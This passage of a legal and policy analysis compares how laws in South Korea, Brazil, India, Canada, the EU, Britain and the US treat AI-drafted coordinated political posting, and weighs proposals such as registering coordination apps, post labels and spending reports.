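The main crime was obstructing Naver's business by feeding false signals to its computers, not coordination or astroturfing. If 5,000 supporters each pasted a comment by hand, as the Victory App's users do, there would be no automatic clicking and probably no offence of this kind, even if the comments were just as misleading. The case is more useful for showing how messages and logs can connect a politician to a campaign.

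### Prizes for video clips in Brazil

Pablo Marçal, a businessman and online personality, ran for mayor of São Paulo in 2024. His supporters entered contests to cut short clips from his videos and post them on their own accounts. Those whose clips got the most views could win money and other prizes. The contests led thousands of people to advertise him, for far less than it would have cost to pay them all.

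In August 2024 an electoral judge suspended Marçal's main social media accounts while the case continued. He opened new ones and narrowly missed the second round in October. In April 2025 a judge barred him from running for office for eight years from the election and fined him R$420,000 for disobeying a court order. São Paulo's regional electoral court upheld the ban by four votes to three in December 2025. He could still appeal to the Superior Electoral Court, so that ruling may not be final. The regional court had ruled in his favour in a separate case about an offer to exchange endorsements for donations.

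Brazilian law lets ordinary citizens support a candidate online but sharply restricts paid online campaigning. A candidate may pay a platform to promote a post, but may not pay people to publish political messages on their own pages. It is a crime to hire a group to post insults about a candidate, or to accept such work. Variant C would therefore be very risky in Brazil even if every post carried a label. The Victory App's scoring system would also look suspicious there if its coins had any value. A judge could compare it to Marçal's contests, in which the chance of a prize kept participants posting even though most won nothing.

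### A shared document in India

Indian police have treated coordination itself as evidence of a crime. In early 2021, supporters of protesting farmers shared an online "toolkit" that suggested hashtags, set times for posting and listed officials to contact. The climate activist Greta Thunberg published a link to it. Police then arrested Disha Ravi, a 22-year-old activist from Bengaluru who had helped edit the document, and accused her of sedition and conspiracy. They said the toolkit was part of a plan that had led to violence in Delhi on 26 January.

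A Delhi judge, Dharmender Rana, released Ravi on bail ten days later. He called the evidence "scanty and sketchy" and found nothing in the toolkit that called for violence. He wrote that creating a WhatsApp group or editing a harmless toolkit was not an offence, and that citizens could use the best lawful means of communication to reach an audience, including one abroad. To connect Ravi with the violence, the police needed evidence of a shared unlawful purpose, not just contact with people who supported the same cause.

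This was a bail decision, not an acquittal, and it does not bind other courts. The case does not appear to have reached trial. India's Supreme Court suspended prosecutions under the old sedition law in 2022, although a new criminal code has since introduced a similar offence. Rana's reasoning is still a useful warning for anyone drafting a rule on coordination apps. The toolkit contained a message, a target and a time to post, which are the elements of a directive, so a law that treated such instructions as suspicious in themselves would have covered this protest.

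### No label in Canada

LogiVote pitched its app to campaigns in Toronto, where Canadian election law would not require a label on the posts. The Canada Elections Act requires election advertisements to name whoever authorised them, but it excludes personal political views that an individual posts online on a non-commercial basis. Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, treats an online message as advertising only if placing it has a cost, so an unpaid supporter's post does not count, even if a campaign wrote all of it.

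A payment to the poster could count as a placement cost, so variant C would probably need a notice. The organiser may also have to register and report its own spending, because an outside group must do so once it spends $500 on partisan activities during an election, and these could include running an app. The public might then see the cost in a report after the vote, but not while reading the posts.

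In November 2024, Canada's chief electoral officer recommended a visible marker on AI-generated election communications, whether paid or unpaid. This would go further than current law, but Parliament does not appear to have adopted it. Bill C-65, a broader election reform bill, had no such rule and died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

### What makes the difference in each system?

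The table shows how each rule would probably apply to the worked example if the facts arose in that country.

| Rule | Decisive fact | Unpaid posts | Posts at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU political advertising rules | Payment | No label | Label naming the sponsor |
| EU AI Act | AI text without proper human review | Label disclosing AI | Label disclosing AI |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risk to elections or debate | Platform must assess the risk | Platform must assess the risk |
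| Romanian annulment | Distortion of the vote | Relevant only in an extreme case | Relevant only in an extreme case |
| British joint campaigning | Common plan among spenders | Groups count shared costs | Groups count shared costs |
| South Korean obstruction law | Automation that deceives a platform | Probably lawful if posted by hand | Probably lawful if posted by hand |
| Brazilian election law | Payment or prizes | Generally lawful | Candidate risks disqualification |
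| Indian toolkit ruling | Unlawful purpose | Coordination alone is lawful | Not considered |
| Canadian election law | Cost of placing the message | No label | Probably a label |

Payment is the easiest of these facts to prove because it leaves a record, usually with an amount. But an organiser with enough willing volunteers can easily avoid paying anyone. Rules based on payment therefore work best against campaigns like the Romanian one, whose influencers had no particular loyalty to the candidate they helped, and worst against a party with a large, enthusiastic membership that can produce the same posts unpaid.

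Automation is a poor substitute for coordination as a legal test, because different parts of a campaign can be automated. KingCrab automated the clicking, while the Victory App automates the writing and leaves the clicking to people. South Korean law covered the first because it deceived Naver's computers. The AI Act covers the second because readers may want to know that a machine wrote the text. Neither law depends on whether one organiser was behind thousands of apparently separate opinions.

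A test based on the effect on voters most closely matches people's worry about these campaigns, but it is the hardest to apply fairly. Nobody could tell how many Romanians had voted for Georgescu because of a scripted video, and the annulment cancelled the votes of millions who had seen no such video or were not persuaded by it. The British rule requires less proof, since a regulator can look for a plan and shared spending without measuring persuasion. But Britain would have to rely on its imprint rule to cover a single organiser with 5,000 volunteers, and nobody has yet tested that rule on a coordination app.

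## What new legal test has been proposed, and would it work?

Most of the rules in these countries apply to people who pay for a campaign or publish its messages. Kunst and colleagues propose regulating the businesses in between. They would require commercial coordination apps to register as political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money to influence elections, or as an equivalent.

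An app would have to register if it met all three of these conditions:

1. Drafting: the app generates, substantially drafts or algorithmically selects what its users publish. Tools that only format or schedule posts do not meet this condition.
2. Direction: the app ties its users to a central directive that determines timing and targeting.
3. Payment: a political actor pays the app's operator to help with coordinated posting.

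The test would apply whether or not the posters received money. It adapts the FEC's three-part test for coordinated communications, which covers dealings between a spender and a candidate's side. The new version doesn't require contact with a candidate, so it could apply to variant D.

### What would registration require, and of whom?

The paper says registered apps would have to reveal their funding sources and "operational intent", but it does not specify what they would file. An ordinary federal PAC appoints a treasurer, keeps records and regularly reports what it receives and spends, including the names of donors who give more than $200 a year. Similar reports from LogiVote could show which campaigns bought its AI comments and which bought only call-centre software. They could also reveal a customer that files no reports of its own, such as the company in variant D.

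Kunst and colleagues put this duty on operators and funders so that posters remain free to speak. They argue that a government could not realistically enforce a rule against individual posters without mass surveillance. App companies are much easier to find because they advertise openly, recruit through app stores and leave financial records.

The paper argues that this approach has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge in the United States because it concerns money and organisation, not the content of posts. It says little can be expected from the deadlocked FEC and suggests that states act first.

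### Relays or partners?

The proposal rests partly on the view that posters are "cognitive proxies" who lend their names to a hidden operator. They consent to each post, but they approve the message instead of writing it. This also makes public opinion harder to gauge. A legislator can learn something from the total when 5,000 people form their views separately, because their mistakes may partly cancel out, but learns mainly how many people were willing to approve a post when they publish 5,000 versions of one directive.

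On the opposing view, posters are partners who pool what little influence they have, or get help expressing opinions they already hold. Kunst and colleagues add that in authoritarian countries, the first person to criticise the government takes the greatest risk. If an app released thousands of critical posts at once, the police might be unable to punish everyone. But the government could use the same software to fake public loyalty.

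Kunst and colleagues would accept the partnership view only if four conditions held together:

- Open access: groups with little money can use the technology on much the same terms as rich ones.
- Visible directives: before posting, supporters can find out who issued a directive, who funds it and what it is for.
- Real editing: supporters can substantially change the draft.
- Accountable operators: the public can identify whoever runs the app, and the operator must disclose as much as other political actors that spend similar sums.

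They conclude that commercial apps fail all four. Their evidence is too thin for such a broad conclusion, since much of it comes from promotional material, which they themselves treat as evidence of what companies offer, not of how customers use it.

On open access, they argue that nearly free text favours whoever builds an app first, but elsewhere they say that falling costs open the field to small domestic groups. Local activists can probably afford the text, but they are less likely to have 5,000 supporters, or money for prizes to attract them, so wealth remains an advantage.

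Whether directives are visible depends more on the customer than on the software. A candidate's campaign could meet this condition, but an outside group with undisclosed funders would fail it using the same app.

The paper's argument about editing is stronger. The Victory App rewards people for posting a finished comment, which encourages them to paste it before thinking about it. But supporters can still rewrite the comment, and the paper gives no figures for how many do.

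The accountability condition is partly circular. The public can identify LogiVote, a named company whose founder gives interviews. Whether it must disclose its political work depends on the law, and no app can comply with a duty that a legislature has not created. The apps' failure to meet the condition is a reason to consider a new law, but it does not show that they were "designed to violate" it, as the paper claims.

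The case for registration holds even if posters do more than pass on the campaign's messages. A supporter who is a real partner has at least as much reason to want to know who funds the campaign as one who only passes messages on. But registration would do little to give poorer groups access or to encourage editing.

### Applying the test

The table applies the three conditions to the worked example and to four more familiar kinds of organising. The organisers in variants A to D are assumed to buy their apps from a vendor.

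| Case | Drafting | Direction | Payment by a political actor | Registration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: candidate's committee, unpaid posters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: outside group at the candidate's request, unpaid posters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: as B, with posters paid $50 a post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: company opposing a bill, unpaid posters | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company is a "political actor" | Probably |
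| Union's phone script, written and run by its own staff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Advocacy group's form letter, sent with rented software | Doubtful, because the group writes the letter | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Scheduling tool with an AI button | Yes, when someone uses the button | Only if a campaign controls the schedule | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Free open-source app run by volunteers | Yes | Yes | No | No |

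Kunst and colleagues admit that tools like the scheduler would need further guidance. The form letter raises a different problem, because it is unclear whether "the app" includes the text a customer loads into it. If it doesn't, the app has drafted nothing. If it does, most advocacy software would meet the drafting condition, including products that have been used for years to send identical letters to legislators.

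The test can also cover campaigns that deceive nobody. Suppose the union hires a firm whose software writes a script for each call and chooses whom to phone and when. The firm would have to register even if every caller began by naming the union. None of the three conditions concerns concealment, although the paper's main objection to these campaigns is that they hide their source. A legislature could correct this by exempting campaigns that name the organiser in every message.

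The test also has no minimum size. A school-board candidate with 30 volunteers and a $20-a-month app could trigger the same duty as a national party. Kunst and colleagues expect regulators to refine the test, and a spending threshold would be easy to add.

Ways of avoiding the test are harder to prevent. An organiser can avoid paying a vendor by building its own app, which the paper says AI coding tools have made cheap. A candidate's committee would still report its costs under existing law, but the company in variant D might report nothing. Legislators could close this gap by replacing the payment condition with a limit on what anyone spends to run the app, including wages for their own staff.

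An organiser could also avoid the direction condition by sending out talking points every Monday and letting supporters choose when and where to post. Or it could publish a prompt for supporters to paste into their own chatbots. Each chatbot would write a different post, but there would be no coordination app to register. Relying on app stores to enforce the rule has a similar weakness, since Words of Iron distributed its ready-made replies through a website.

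Even an improved payment condition would not cover volunteers who run a free app at low cost. That is a flaw if the law is meant to tell readers that one organiser prompted 5,000 posts, because the volunteers' app can mislead readers as much as LogiVote's can. It matters less if the law is meant to expose hidden money, since the volunteers spend little.

### Is a coordination app a political committee?

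An app vendor does not fit well into the existing definition of a political committee in US federal law. It covers a group that receives more than $1,000 in contributions, or makes more than $1,000 in expenditures, in a calendar year. Both terms refer to money meant to influence a federal election.

The FEC's *Supplemental E&J on political committee status* (2007) explains that the Supreme Court narrowed this definition in two ways. A group's spending on messages made independently of candidates counts only if the messages expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat. Unless a candidate controls the group, its "major purpose" must also be the nomination or election of a candidate. The Court added these limits in *Buckley* because the statute might otherwise have covered groups that mainly discuss issues.

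No fixed percentage of spending proves a major purpose. The FEC compares a group's campaign work with its other activities and considers the group's public statements about itself. In 2004 it declined to classify groups by tax status instead, and in its full explanation in the Federal Register it defended examining each organisation's conduct. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that another judge had approved this case-by-case method.

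LogiVote would probably not meet either part of the definition. A campaign that pays LogiVote the normal price for software is buying a service, not making a contribution, and the expenditure is the campaign's own. LogiVote's main purpose is presumably to earn money, like that of a printer, which does not become a political committee by printing leaflets for candidates.

Among the organisers, the committee in variant A is already a political committee, and so is the group in variants B and C if it is a super PAC. A charity that ran one election app alongside years of conservation work might not be one. The company in variant D would not be, because it runs a business and its campaign concerns no candidate. The existing definition therefore covers mostly organisers who already file reports, and leaves out the vendor and the company, for whom the new test would matter most.

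PAC status would also bring contribution limits along with reporting requirements. Under federal law, an ordinary PAC may accept no more than $5,000 a year from an individual and nothing from a corporation. If a vendor's sales counted as contributions, these limits would restrict the sale of software for political speech, which is far harder to defend than a reporting rule. The proposal's phrase "or equivalent entities" leaves room for a better solution, a separate register that requires reports but imposes no limits.

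State laws might escape the major-purpose test, but appeals courts disagree about how far. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit rejected a North Carolina law that covered groups for which elections were only one of several major purposes. Two years later the Ninth Circuit upheld a Washington law with a similarly broad definition. A state register of coordination apps would probably have a better chance in court in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, than in North Carolina.

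### Labels on posts

Legislators have so far shown more interest in labels than in registering apps. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act* (2026), or PAID Act, has the same goal as Campaign Legal Center's petition on influencers. When a political committee pays for someone's online post, the post would have to say so clearly, and the committee would have to tell the poster about the rule. Committee employees could post on their own accounts without a label unless posting was their main job. The rule would apply from January 2027 even if the FEC had not written regulations by then.

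Variant C would need labels under this bill if the outside group were a political committee. It is less clear whether the unpaid posts in variants A and B would need them. A committee that buys software to write a supporter's post is arguably "financing" that post, but the bill requires committees to notify "the person to whom the disbursement is made", which makes sense only if the poster receives the money. The bill would not apply to the company in variant D because it is not a political committee.

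Senator Adam Schiff introduced a Senate version in July 2026, but it had not received a vote by early August, according to Austin (2026), *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters*. At that time New York was considering a similar rule, and bills in Utah and Georgia had failed. Schiff's other proposal, the AI Ads Act, targets the use of AI to fraudulently misrepresent candidates, according to Semafor's *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*. The act would not affect a supporter who posts an AI-written opinion as their own.

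The Florida Senate's *An act relating to online media transparency* (2026), as filed, was broader in that it would have required certain content creators to disclose any sponsorship, with an additional filing to the state if the sponsor was foreign. That could matter if the company in variant D paid its posters.

California has gone furthest. Its regulator could previously enforce the state's labelling rule only by asking a court to order compliance, which could take months. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1130 on 19 September 2026, and hidden payments now carry a fine of $5,000 a post (Stan, *California will fine paid political posts $5,000*, 2026). According to CalMatters' *AB 1130* (2026), the poster and the committee are jointly liable, so the state can collect the whole penalty from either.

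This would penalize the posters instead of sparing them. If variant C supported a candidate for governor, a supporter who earned $50 and forgot the label could owe $5,000. Dustin Torreverde, a content creator in Southern California, told Austin that penalties and legal fees would be very hard on small creators. Joint liability partly answers this objection, since the regulator can pursue the committee, which must also warn posters about the penalties. The law would be safer if it required the regulator to pursue the committee first and fined posters only when they deliberately remove a label.

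A more basic objection is that labels may not change what readers think. Shaka Smith, an influencer in Los Angeles, opened a paid video for the candidate Tom Steyer by calling it an advertisement, and still believed the video had influenced his followers. Kunst and colleagues suggest that messages from friends may stay persuasive even when readers know a machine wrote them. They also raise the possibility that labels could make people distrust all political posts. Even if a label changed nobody's mind, readers would still learn who paid.

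### Limits on posting speed

Kunst and colleagues suggest that platforms could limit how fast users approve and publish AI-generated text, giving people time to consider what they are posting. They acknowledge that this could burden people who depend on AI to write, including non-native speakers and people with communication difficulties. A platform could address this by setting the limit high enough to affect only unusually heavy users.

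But a generous speed limit would barely affect a coordination app, because 5,000 supporters could each post once without exceeding it. Such a limit is better suited to a few people who post hundreds of times. A platform could instead limit the total posts arriving from one app, but Victory App users paste their comments by hand, so the platform may not know that an app was involved.

The proposal also includes labels written by users, similar to the context notes some platforms display. These would identify a campaign without judging individual posters. An organiser could tell its supporters to flood that system too. Requiring agreement among users who usually disagree might make this harder, but it would also delay the label.

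### A public archive of directives

The organiser could file each instruction behind the posts with a regulator, along with a few sample drafts and the name of whoever paid, and an archive would publish the instructions. Researchers could then compare them with public posts, which would be much more reliable than looking for suspicious similarities alone. The nearest model is the California Legislature's *Digital Advertisement Transparency and Accountability Act*, a 2023–24 bill under which committees would give the state copies of their digital advertisements.

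Organisers would object that opponents could read their plans. A regulator could address this by publishing directives after a week or two, although a delay near election day would make the archive less useful to voters. Activists have a stronger objection, because telling members what to say is part of organising, and a broad archive would cover documents like the Indian farmers' toolkit. The archive could omit supporters' names and cover only organisers who spent a substantial amount. It would still reveal what a group tells its own members, which a financial report does not.

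### Reports by whoever pays

A simpler law would require a public report from anyone who spends more than a set amount on getting other people to publish supplied messages. It would apply whether the organiser bought an app or built one, and whether the posts concerned a candidate or a bill. The report would name the organiser and its main funders and state the cost, but would not name posters. AB 1130 already requires a small part of this, since committees must mark payments for other people's posts in their campaign reports.

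AI has made a campaign's text cheap, but not its recruitment, prizes or staff. A well-written law would count all of these costs towards the threshold, so an organiser could not easily stay below it just by using AI. A very small group with a free app might still escape, which is probably acceptable because the same threshold leaves volunteers alone.

A report also reaches readers late, if at all. The law could reduce this problem by requiring the organiser to name itself in every directive. Posters would then know whom they were helping and could tell anyone who asked, without adding anything to their own posts. This rule would be more likely to survive exacting scrutiny under the First Amendment than a compulsory label on unpaid speech, and it would address the concern about hidden directives more directly than PAC registration would.

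Kunst and colleagues propose two further measures for platforms. They want EU researchers to have a guaranteed minimum of data, including posting times, connections between accounts and clusters of similar content, because platforms have delayed or refused some existing requests. They also want penalties for platforms whose algorithms promote coordinated AI-written posts regardless of signs of coordination. Those posts are hard to distinguish from ones that are simply popular, so they propose starting with compulsory risk reports and adding penalties only after regulators have workable definitions.

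Any federal version of these rules would need an agency able to enforce it. A commentary from Harvard's Ash Center urges Congress to settle how the FEC, the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC divide responsibility for digital campaigning, and to fund enforcement. For a law on coordination apps, that division would matter most in variant D, which is outside the FEC's authority.
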